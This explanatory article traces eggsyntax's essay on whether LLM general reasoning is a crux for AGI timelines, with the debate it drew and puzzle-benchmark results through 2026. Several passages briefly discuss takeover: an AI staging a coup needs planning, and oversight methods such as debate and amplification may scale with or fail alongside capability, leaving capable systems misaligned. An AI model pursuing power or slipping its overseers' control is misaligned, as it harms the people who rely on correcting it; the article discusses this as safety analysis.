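# "LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux" by eggsyntax: the argument, its two futures and the evidence since

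## The question the post asks and the two futures it describes

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is an essay on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as most people. An AI safety researcher who posts as eggsyntax published the essay on 24 June 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. On the forum, a timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to reach AGI, and a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The title therefore means that whether LLMs can reason in situations unlike those in their training data should affect a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

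eggsyntax offered the seven-minute post as an introduction to a disagreement, with some evidence on each side, rather than as a review of the literature. On whether LLMs can reason generally, eggsyntax wrote "I genuinely don't know!" In December 2025, eggsyntax looked back and separated two independent claims that the post had combined. The first was that the answer matters a great deal for timelines, which eggsyntax still believed. The second was that people should be unsure of the answer, but eggsyntax had since become much more confident that LLMs do reason generally.

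### Two views from mid-2024

According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he responded by founding an investment fund for AGI and releasing a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based the date on a count of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms had added roughly another half. He expected larger computers to add two to three orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and algorithms to add one to three. His best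 guess for the total was five, a hundred-thousandfold increase. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about that size, and he compared the difference in ability between those two models to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

Aschenbrenner's argument rests mostly on scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). He also counted on what he called "unhobbling", which means letting a model think at length before it answers, operate a computer, and absorb the background that a new employee picks up in the first month. Together these would produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could hire like an employee and leave to work on a project for weeks. After commenters objected that the forecast had never rested on scaling alone, eggsyntax added a footnote on unhobbling,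 but pointed out that Aschenbrenner's central graph shows only the growth of the underlying models. Aschenbrenner allowed for large error bars, since developers might run out of text to train on or unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots.

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, held nearly the opposite view. On 11 June 2024, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, opened a public contest to beat ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles (ARC Prize's day-one update, 2024). In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of small grids and applies it to a new grid. The first team to solve 85% of the puzzles would win $500,000. The organisers meant the contest to challenge the belief that LLMs would simply scale up to AGI, which ARC Prize's six-month review (2024) described as the dominant public view until that summer.

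Chollet explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024). He described an LLM as an "interpolative memory" that stores many small solution programs and retrieves whichever fits the problem. He defined intelligence as the ability to assemble a new program when no stored one fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although the procedure is identical. Scaling adds programs and so raises a model's skill, but Chollet thought it did not make the model more intelligent. He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI.

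Under Patel's questioning, he conceded that LLMs generalize to a degree, because a fixed number of parameters forces them to compress what they learn into reusable pieces. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to tasks truly new to it. He also expected AGI to come from combining neural networks with a search over possible programs, so he thought AGI was possible but required a missing part that would be hard to develop.

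Aschenbrenner and Chollet meant somewhat different things by AGI. Aschenbrenner meant a system that could fully do his job or his friends' jobs. Chollet meant the ability to master any new task quickly from very little data, and he accepted that memorization might automate many jobs whose content stays fixed. They disagree most about work that changes from day to day, such as AI research.

### What counts as general reasoning

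Eggsyntax used "general reasoning" to mean the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, combined with the ability to do so in novel situations. Writers on the subject use different terms for this. Those who write about "planning" mostly mean the careful steps, while Chollet's "intelligence" is mostly the handling of novelty. In a footnote, eggsyntax conceded that the definition was incomplete and invited readers to substitute whatever reasoning the post's test problems require. That was practical, but it tied the concept to a few tests, and eggsyntax later wrote that nearly all the evidence from them had stopped holding up within four months.

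People do not fully meet the definition either. Seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe has simple rules, but hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training or an external aid. This example led eggsyntax to warn that people feel any general intelligence should manage tasks close to ordinary human experience, and that tasks far from it should not count. An LLM that fails at something people find easy may lack general reasoning, or it may be familiar with different problems.

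The post's doubt about LLMs is milder than the "stochastic parrot" claim that they perform only shallow statistical inference on their training text. eggsyntax thought that claim obviously false, given that LLMs appear to build internal models of the world, but suspected that treating them as fully general might be an overcorrection. The post takes seriously the possibility that LLMs do more than parrot, but that much of what looks like reasoning is a simple extension of examples from a body of text too vast for anyone to picture. It asks what an LLM can do in ordinary use, where the model reads back its own output as it goes and can therefore work in stages. It leaves aside what an LLM can compute in a single forward pass, the one run through the network that produces the next word or fragment of a word.

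In November 2024 eggsyntax published a follow-up, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), and in the comments beneath it tried to break the idea into components:

- the ability to perform deduction, induction and abduction (reasoning from premises to conclusions, from cases to rules, and from evidence to a likely explanation);
- the ability to do this step by step with almost no errors, apart from those that come with induction and abduction on limited data;
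- the ability to do it in any domain;
- the ability to use all of this to build a self-consistent internal model of the domain in question.

eggsyntax described the list of criteria as provisional. A commenter replied that people make a great many errors and solve hard problems with patchy models of those problems, and eggsyntax agreed that at least the criteria for error and consistency are matters of degree. This complicates the crux, because if general reasoning comes in degrees, a forecaster needs to know both how much of it LLMs have and how much an AI researcher's job requires.

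### Three questions in order

eggsyntax divided the problem into questions that depend on one another:

1. Is the limitation real, or does it only appear to exist?
2. If it is real, will scaling remove it, or is it fundamental to LLMs?
3. If it is fundamental, can scaffolding and tools overcome it?

Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it goals, memory and repeated calls; a tool is something the model can call on, such as an interpreter that runs Python code. The case for longer timelines depends on the answers to all three questions, because even a real limit would cause little delay if scaling removed it or a Python interpreter made it harmless. eggsyntax considered including a flowchart of this reasoning in the post but left it out, then supplied it in a reply to a commenter who could not see where the hope for longer timelines came from.

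People began to suspect that the limit was real because LLMs did badly at tasks that should not have given a general reasoner such trouble. By mid-2024 LLMs could write decent code and handle many scientific problems, but they struggled with planning, scheduling and ARC's puzzles, which people find fairly straightforward.

Still, the failures might have a simple cause that scaling would fix. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had argued, also in conversation with Patel, that LLMs fail at long tasks because they are slightly unreliable at each step. If a model errs on 5% of steps and can't correct its mistakes, it has about a 46% chance of completing a 15-step task. With a 1% error rate, the chance rises to 86%. On this account, a larger model could succeed by making fewer errors, without gaining any new ability. But even the largest models still failed almost completely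 at a block-stacking puzzle once researchers had disguised its wording, which eggsyntax took as evidence against this explanation.

The case for scaffolding and tools was similarly mixed. An LLM could pass a planning problem to a conventional planning program, or write code and let a computer run it. But AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early attempts to turn LLMs into agents, had disappointed the many people who expected them to work, and eggsyntax thought the most plausible reason was that LLMs struggle with planning and novelty. Using tools is also slow, because the model has to write out its request, wait, and then read the result. The author compared relying heavily on this to a computer that keeps swapping data between memory and disk until it nearly stops. Tools might therefore still help in research, where a good answer is worth a long wait, but much less in work that calls for constant quick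 judgment.

### If the limit holds, and if it does not

In the first future the post describes, LLMs cannot do certain kinds of reasoning, the next couple of orders of magnitude of scaling do not help, and scaffolding does not adequately compensate. The world is then at least one significant breakthrough away from dangerous AGI. eggsyntax joked that it is hard to imagine an AI system carrying out a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting with several other instances of itself. Taking power requires planning and coordination under unfamiliar conditions, so a system without general reasoning would lack the ability that makes AGI dangerous in this way, though people could still misuse it.

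The post gives no date for this future. In the comments, eggsyntax called the missing breakthrough one "of unknown difficulty" and concluded only that nobody could then extrapolate timelines from the progress of LLMs so far. When a commenter suggested that modest changes to the design of LLMs might be enough, eggsyntax replied that the post had counted such changes as breakthroughs. The breakthrough could therefore come soon, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* has since argued that needing a new paradigm does not by itself put AGI far off.

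In the other future, LLMs face no fundamental obstacle. Eggsyntax says Aschenbrenner's forecast then becomes "much more plausible". Another couple of orders of magnitude could produce the drop-in AI researcher, and progress would then probably be very fast because AI would be doing AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that they would remove any remaining obstacles to automation. Under this assumption, the arrival of a competent AI researcher matters more than the arrival of AGI, because such a researcher would soon lead to AGI.

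The two futures therefore diverge on whether LLMs can accelerate AI research. On the page that collects the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax noted that many fast scenarios depend on this acceleration, which in turn depends on LLMs being able to reason in new domains. A limit on general reasoning would remove what drives those scenarios. In June 2024 eggsyntax's estimate favoured the faster future, with a 65% chance that the current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. The author added that this was too loosely defined to bet on.

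The difference matters to people who work on AI safety because there are too few of them to prepare equally for every timeline. Someone who expects LLMs to lead straight to AGI has reason to focus on existing models and on measures that companies and governments could adopt within a few years. If AGI requires a breakthrough first, research that takes longer becomes more worthwhile, and detailed study of today's models is more likely to be wasted, since the dangerous system may work differently.

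The answer may also affect which safety methods succeed. A commenter on the post observed that two proposals for supervising very capable AI, debate and iterated distillation and amplification, rely on breaking a hard task into easier parts, which is closely related to planning. The same weakness in LLMs' reasoning might therefore be holding back both AGI and the methods for controlling it. Another participant found this mildly reassuring, because the methods would start to work at about the time people needed them. This reasoning fails if developers reach AGI without relying on breaking tasks into parts.

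## Whether a reasoning limit would mean longer timelines

Some commenters on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* thought that LLMs reasoned badly but still expected AGI soon. One compared an LLM to a weak student who gets by on an enormous amount of study, yet put "real" AGI only one to fifteen years away. This commenter thought it would require a second breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs, but expected the search to be quick because it was well funded, labs were publishing much of their research, and only one researcher had to find the answer. Someone can therefore accept that LLMs have this limit without expecting a long timeline. The expected delay depends on whether scaling or scaffolding would make up for the limit and, if neither would, on how long the breakthrough would take.

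### Scaling and reliability

Douglas and Bricken attribute LLMs' failures at long tasks to small errors at each step. This explanation favours scaling because such errors compound. If a model errs on a fraction *p* of steps and every one of *n* steps must succeed, its chance of finishing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 5% error rate, it has only a 46% chance of completing 15 steps. The longest task it would finish at least half the time is about 13 steps at a 5% error rate, 69 at 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model complete tasks roughly ten times as long, so a modest improvement could look like a new ability to plan.

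The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that caught four out of five of its own mistakes would reduce a 5% error rate to 1% without any scaling. The calculation also assumes that the model can usually do every kind of step. If a task includes a step that the model cannot do at all, greater reliability elsewhere will not help. Unreliability should therefore cause failures mainly in long tasks, while a missing ability should cause them even in short ones.

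In 2025 Patel asked the two researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether "extra nines of reliability" were still what agents lacked. Douglas predicted that within about a year software agents would do nearly as much work as a junior engineer does in a day. Bricken agreed but expected uneven results, since agents could already save a day on routine website code. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That fits the reliability account, although programming is an unusually favorable test of it, because an agent can run its code and catch many of its errors.

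One commenter on eggsyntax's post denied that larger models always make fewer errors. The commenter's example was Flux1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, which often gave people more plasticky skin than much smaller, earlier models did. eggsyntax replied that scale reliably reduces loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, but that realistic skin is a different quality and much harder to judge. They added that general reasoning is hard to judge too. This supports scaling laws but leaves a gap in the argument from reliability, because better prediction of text does not guarantee fewer errors at each step of a plan.

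The same commenter pointed out that even if scale were enough for AGI, the necessary scale might be centuries away. Short timelines require an affordable scale to be enough. Another commenter cited the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's principle that a capability will probably emerge if it would help a model predict its training data. General reasoning would help, but as a reply pointed out, so would a perfect simulation of the user, which seems very unlikely to emerge soon. The principle therefore can't be used to predict when either would emerge.

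### Scaffolding

eggsyntax had once expected scaffolding to work. In 2023 LLMs seemed smart and general, and apparently lacked only goals and long-term memory. AutoGPT and BabyAGI supplied both by calling a model repeatedly in a loop, and the results were poor. The models also failed at tasks that looked basic for something so capable. eggsyntax concluded that people should question their first impression of how general LLMs were.

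A commenter could not see why anyone would give scaffolding more than a 5% chance of failing. They argued that new software often takes years to live up to its marketing, that nobody should have expected the first publicly shared attempts to succeed, and that people could call whatever eventually worked "scaffolding". eggsyntax answered the last point by limiting the word to the system around the model, so a breakthrough that produced a better model would not count. eggsyntax was also reluctant to put more than 95% on almost any claim in this area. For eggsyntax, the best reason for doubt was that many people had tried scaffolding without useful results, despite no obvious obstacle. The commenter still expected a solution within years, as with other hard software problems.

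A year of disappointing products is weak evidence of a permanent limit, particularly since the parts of a scaffold can improve along with the model. An employee of the search company You.com gave the example of letting an LLM write and run Python code, which works better as models write fewer bugs and get better at fixing them. The company found that web search and tools made its models noticeably more capable, but it mostly kept to tasks of fewer than a dozen steps.

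Another commenter worried about the opposite mistake, in which scaffolding makes a model look more general than it is. The commenter compared this to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war with Israel, which drilled scripted movements exhaustively so that its officers did not have to make complex decisions in the field. The army fought as though it had a competent officer corps until the script ran out, and then its units lost cohesion. Similarly, a developer can break a job into pieces that an LLM handles well, run each piece many times and pass the failures to people. The system earns money, but the developer has done the hard part, and a new job needs a new script. The commenter thought that much of the economic value of intelligence comes from being able to write such a script oneself.

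eggsyntax agreed that success of this kind would not be good evidence of general reasoning, but had meant general-purpose scaffolding. Another participant noted that people also rely on general tools, such as a text editor that helps with a very broad range of work. Nor do people usually schedule meetings in their heads, as a further commenter observed; they use a shared calendar. What matters for timelines is how a scaffolded model performs on work that the scaffold's designers did not foresee, and AI research contains a lot of it.

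Even if debate and iterated distillation and amplification stall or succeed together with LLM agents, things could still go wrong in two ways, according to the participant who found this link mildly reassuring. Developers might return to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward and may not need tasks that split neatly into parts. Or splitting tasks might make systems more capable without keeping them aligned with what people want.

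### How long a breakthrough would take

If neither scaling nor scaffolding is enough, the argument for longer timelines depends on how hard the missing breakthrough is to make. One commenter thought that needing a breakthrough mostly makes the date more uncertain. Once somebody made it, smaller systems might compete with the largest LLMs, and very powerful AI could arrive earlier than Aschenbrenner's trend lines suggest. Another accepted that a limit lengthens the expected timeline, but thought the effect was too small or too uncertain to justify ignoring very short timelines. These views are compatible, because a limit can move the middle of a forecast later and still leave a substantial chance of an early date.

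A third commenter expected a delay of perhaps a couple of years, because many capable people were working on the problem with obvious ideas to try, and cheaper computing power would let them test those ideas faster. eggsyntax replied that major architectural breakthroughs might be rare, since several machine-learning researchers had said the last real one was the transformer. eggsyntax added that if LLMs stalled, investors might stop paying for ever-larger computer clusters, which would end the growth in computing power the commenter was relying on.

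The commenter replied that 2017 was not long ago and that training had advanced in important ways since then, including by using human ratings to shape a model's answers. If LLMs brought little commercial disruption, the commenter put the chance of a stall at about 30%, but thought research would continue in labs and universities even then. eggsyntax found this plausible but noted that it departed from the original claim that computing power determines timelines.

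Smaller changes to the transformer might also be enough. eggsyntax was cautious about this because researchers had published a huge number of supposed improvements that nobody had adopted. Outsiders could not tell whether the ideas had failed or the large labs had never tested them properly. Another commenter blamed the cost of scale, which would slow incremental progress because nobody can train a model the size of GPT-5 ten thousand times with small variations. But a participant who had worked with large neural networks since 2004 said the trade-off between big runs and small experiments was old, and believed a substantially better design would show its advantage even at small scale.

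### LLMs as a way to their own replacement

One commenter did not expect transformers to become AGI but still had short timelines. On this view, LLMs would improve until they could automate the search for better algorithms, and somebody would use them to find an architecture dramatically better than the transformer. A model built on that architecture would then search more competently and find a still better architecture, which would become AGI. eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but saw LLMs' trouble with planning as some evidence, though "hardly conclusive", that they would be poor at such a search. This route therefore still depends on the crux, because LLMs would have to reason well enough to do this kind of research.

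Another participant thought LLMs were inherently bad at searching an unfamiliar domain. In this person's experience, LLMs retrieved ideas well but suggested few insightful ones. eggsyntax responded by citing *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a study of the chess program Leela, whose network is a transformer but not an LLM. If that network had learned to look several moves ahead, weakness at search might not be fundamental to transformers.

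The commenter ChosunOne objected that a separate algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, does Leela's searching. It explores possible continuations, using the network's evaluations to choose which to examine further. The network could have learned to recognise promising sequences of moves from the results of those searches without comparing alternatives itself. eggsyntax withdrew the paper as evidence but was not persuaded that LLMs are inherently bad at search. ChosunOne claimed only that transformers probably search inefficiently, and the exchange left both with little evidence about LLMs.

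LLMs may not need full generality to speed up research. In a related discussion, a LessWrong commenter argued that people almost never reason in truly new domains either. They learn most of their concepts from others and may invent a new one only a few times in a lifetime. An LLM with limited generality could therefore outperform people at most tasks and ask for help with the rest. The commenter suggested that productivity might rise nearly a hundredfold if an LLM solved 99% of the problems in AI research.

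That figure is a ceiling, and it assumes that the remaining 1% of problems takes 1% of the time. If those problems took a fifth of researchers' time, automation could achieve at most a fivefold increase, which would still shorten the wait for a breakthrough considerably. A commenter on eggsyntax's post likewise expected better coding assistants to speed up algorithm research before they reached human-level reasoning. At the time, the commenter considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, the first model to be even occasionally useful.

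Patel has been more sceptical that automated researchers will supply what LLMs lack. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that leading systems still lack the core learning ability that AGI requires. His example was robotics. People need very little practice to do useful work with a remotely operated robot, whereas developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a model to pick up dishes. He reported the counterargument that this laborious training only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher, whose million copies would then solve the problem. That works only if AI research doesn't require the ability that Patel says is missing.

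### The dispute in 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander addressed the question of delay in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In an earlier exchange with him, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had written *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and answered "Probably so". Alexander accepted this for the sake of argument and asked how large the shift would have to be. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects it to use deep learning but not LLMs, so Alexander considered a breakthrough as important as the transformer, then nine years old, and one as important as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010.

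He estimated the wait with Lindy's Law. As *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains it, someone who knows only how long a process has lasted should expect it to continue for about that long again. Under this rule, a process that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. The median wait is then nine years for another advance like the transformer and sixteen for another like deep learning. The first has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and the second has the same chance of arriving within about five.

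Alexander emphasised the early dates because many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI have a similar period in mind. But the formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years in the first case and 48 in the second. In June 2024, when eggsyntax used the transformer's age to suggest that breakthroughs are rare, the transformer was seven years old. The same formula would have put the median date for the next breakthrough in 2031, four years after Aschenbrenner's 2027. On that estimate, a reasoning limit does lengthen timelines, but by less than people tend to imagine when they hear that AGI needs a new paradigm.

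Alexander's readers criticized the rule. In 2018 it would have predicted another advance like the transformer within a year. In 2007, forty years after the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, it would have predicted another forty-year wait, though by Alexander's own chronology deep learning was three years away. One reader instead measured the gap between those two advances and got 40 to 50 years. Alexander replied that recent breakthroughs should count for more because the pace may have changed. Others pointed out that his list omitted the 1980s work on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. The estimate depends heavily on which advances a person counts, so it is more useful as an argument against confidence that AGI is distant than as a forecast.

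Alexander also argued, without relying on Lindy's Law, that labs have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep improving, but would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had if scaling stopped working. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, but a new design could use computers that already exist. He therefore expected progress to resume where LLMs had stopped, at the same rate. If he is right, forecasters can extrapolate from LLMs even if LLMs never become AGI, whereas eggsyntax said nobody could do so if a breakthrough was necessary.

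A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took OpenAI's o1 as a sign that the leading labs can innovate when existing methods bring diminishing returns. The same participant said their median estimate for superintelligence shifted between decades and single-digit years, depending on whom they had talked with most recently. People who expect LLMs to fall short also disagree widely about timelines. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, while a commenter on *A Bear Case* thought a timeline of decades was plausible but perhaps less than 50% likely.

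The prediction of a few months' confusion is the weakest part of Alexander's case. As one of his readers observed, smaller labs that cannot afford to compete on scale already have a strong reason to try the alternatives, so the large labs may not have many good ideas left to try. Another reader expected a stall to cause an economic crash and cut investment in AI by orders of magnitude, a stronger version of eggsyntax's point about funding. Someone replied that scaling had seemed to stall briefly around 2024 without causing a crash, and that demand for existing models would still justify new data centres, but conceded that a stall lasting several years would be bad for the economy.

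## Theory and puzzle tests, before and after reasoning models

The length of any delay matters only if LLMs have a reasoning limit in the first place. One possible reason for such a limit is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass does no more sequential work on a hard problem than on an easy one. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the consequences in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Under a common assumption about the network's numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside this class.

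A transformer can solve more kinds of problems if it writes out intermediate steps, because the text then serves as working memory, but it needs more than a handful of steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that if the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, it can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. In the proofs, the transformer writes a log of the machine's actions. To find the symbol under the machine's read-write head, it adds up the head's past movements, finds the last time the head was in that position, and reads what the machine wrote there.

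eggsyntax cited Merrill and Sabharwal for a limited point: nobody can rule out general reasoning in LLMs on the ground that the architecture makes it impossible. That doesn't mean that training a model to predict text teaches it to reason. A commenter argued more hopefully that a neural network can approximate any function, so an LLM should be able to learn any behaviour from the right data. This has the same gap, since a suitable set of parameters can exist without training ever finding it. Kolaitis and Sengupta still list the link between these theorems and real trained models as a central challenge for the field. Whether LLMs reason generally is therefore a matter for experiment, and in June 2024 eggsyntax relied on three puzzle tests.

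### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks with one hand. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. In the obfuscated version, called Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated words replace the familiar ones but the rules stay the same. The table gives one small problem in both forms, from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

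| | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange; red, orange and yellow are on the table; the hand is empty | b craves c; planet a, planet c, planet d; harmony |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | c craves b |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

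The obfuscated prompt states every rule, such as which facts must be true before an "attack" and which are true after it. Someone who reasons from the rules can solve both versions, but someone who relies on having read a lot about stacking blocks will struggle with the obfuscated one.

Valmeekam and colleagues used 600 problems with three to five blocks. In November 2024 eggsyntax reported that o1-preview had raised the best score on the plain version from 57.6% to 97.8%. o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September, was the first public reasoning model, an LLM trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The 57.6% was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with one worked example in the prompt. o1-preview had no example, and Llama 3.1 405B had already reached 62.6% without one, so the real gain was a little smaller. The change was more striking on the obfuscated version,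 where the best score rose from 0.8% to 52.8% without an example and from 4.3% to 41.6% with one.

o1-preview was still far from reliable. On 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it recognised only 27 of them and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

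Several people thought the obfuscated test had been unfair to the earlier models. eggsyntax noted that phrases such as "pain object" are unnatural in English, and that a further version made of random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person. eggsyntax considered rerunning the experiment in natural sentences and thought it plausible either that LLMs would do much better or that they wouldn't. Some evidence suggests that the odd wording doesn't fully explain the low scores. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a glossary that translated every odd term back into blocks, it still solved only 10% of the puzzles, compared with about 35% on the plain version.

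*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested the open reasoning model QwQ-32B on the same puzzles under 15 sets of replacement words. The model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the words suggested a coherent activity of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the words were unrelated. The study varied vocabulary rather than grammar, so it isn't the experiment eggsyntax had in mind, but it suggests that more natural wording could have made the test harder.

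The comparison with people was weak too. The original researchers had picked one of the 600 problems at random and given it to 50 people, 78% of whom solved it. A commenter pointed out that giving five problems to ten people each would have been far more informative. With only 50 people, the 78% figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way from chance alone, and it doesn't show how hard the other 599 problems are. The commenter thought GPT-4 was perhaps half as good as people at the plain version, with huge error bars.

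Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave LLMs 360 new planning problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and allowed them no tools. They also tested an obfuscated version, in which they replaced every name with a random string. GPT-4.1 solved 20 plain problems and no obfuscated ones, whereas GPT-5 solved 205 and 152. eggsyntax had written in June 2024 that the sceptics' case would be stronger if GPT-5 showed little improvement at this kind of reasoning, so GPT-5's large improvement counts against them. In 2026 the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 plain and 231 obfuscated problems. The best conventional planner solved 234, taking at most half an hour on each, but it ran on a single processor and used a tiny fraction of the energy.

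### Scheduling

The evidence about scheduling proved unreliable almost as soon as eggsyntax posted it. It came from NATURAL PLAN, a 2024 benchmark of trip and meeting planning problems written in ordinary language. A commenter who read the paper's examples found that one meeting problem seemed to have no solution. The official answer had the traveller go between two San Francisco neighbourhoods in ten minutes, but the problem never gave a travel time between them. The answer also left out someone the traveller was required to meet.

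Another example was a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, a total of 16 days. The sum works only if a travel day counts as a full day in both cities. The commenter pointed out that under this rule, someone who travelled between cities every day could fit 28 days of visits into the 14 days, and the problem would no longer have the single solution the benchmark's creators said it had. eggsyntax added a warning to the post. A low score on such a test may reflect a sensible reading of the question.

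### ARC

The 2024 version of ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1. Shortly before eggsyntax's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had done very well on it by combining GPT-4o with a Python interpreter. GPT-4o wrote many short programs, each a guess at the puzzle's rule, and the system kept those that reproduced the example grids. It solved 72% of the puzzles in ARC's training set. Greenblatt acknowledged that the system worked quite differently from a person, and that LLMs would do considerably worse than people if limited to a comparable amount of reasoning. Both camps could cite the result, because the system was the kind of hybrid that Chollet favoured.

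eggsyntax had called the puzzles reasonably easy for smart humans, and a commenter objected that nobody had measured this. The claim rested on two people. They had scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and had solved all of them between them, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Others cited a study in which people averaged 84%, but its puzzles came from the easier training set. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. That guarantees that every puzzle is within somebody's reach, which is different from knowing what an average person would score.

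On ARC's public evaluation puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training, also scored 21%. The ARC results were therefore much weaker evidence than the Blocksworld results that something fundamental had changed.

The large gains came later. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model in December 2025 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54%. By November 2026, its *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

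In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a third version of its test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, learn how the game responds, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, according to R&D World. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

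Models that do well on one version of ARC-AGI do not always do well on the next. In October 2026, the smaller model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ARC-AGI-1 score was therefore a poor measure of its ability to adapt to anything new. The strongest models, however, now do well on all three.

### The four forecasts

In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, eggsyntax argued that o1-preview's scores should make everyone think it more likely that LLMs will scale straight to AGI. When a commenter mentioned that o1-preview did very badly on a new set of research-level mathematics problems, eggsyntax defended the narrower claim that the model had overturned the best evidence that LLMs could not reason about novel problems at all. The puzzle scores support the narrower claim much better than the broad one.

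eggsyntax also revised four forecasts about the puzzles, along with one about AI research.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | Yes, but not through scale alone |
| LLMs on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | Yes if OpenAI's o3 counts as an LLM on its own |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with Python and a loop, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% | Probably yes |
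| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% | Yes |

All four concern a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the only version at the time, rather than the prize. No one had claimed the grand prize by the end of the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2 and limited entrants' computing power.

eggsyntax treated the first forecast as settled in November 2024. Larger models had indeed done better at plain Blocksworld, but the jump that prompted the update came from reasoning training and from letting the model work for longer on each problem. If "as they scale" means only bigger models and more data, o1-preview was the wrong evidence.

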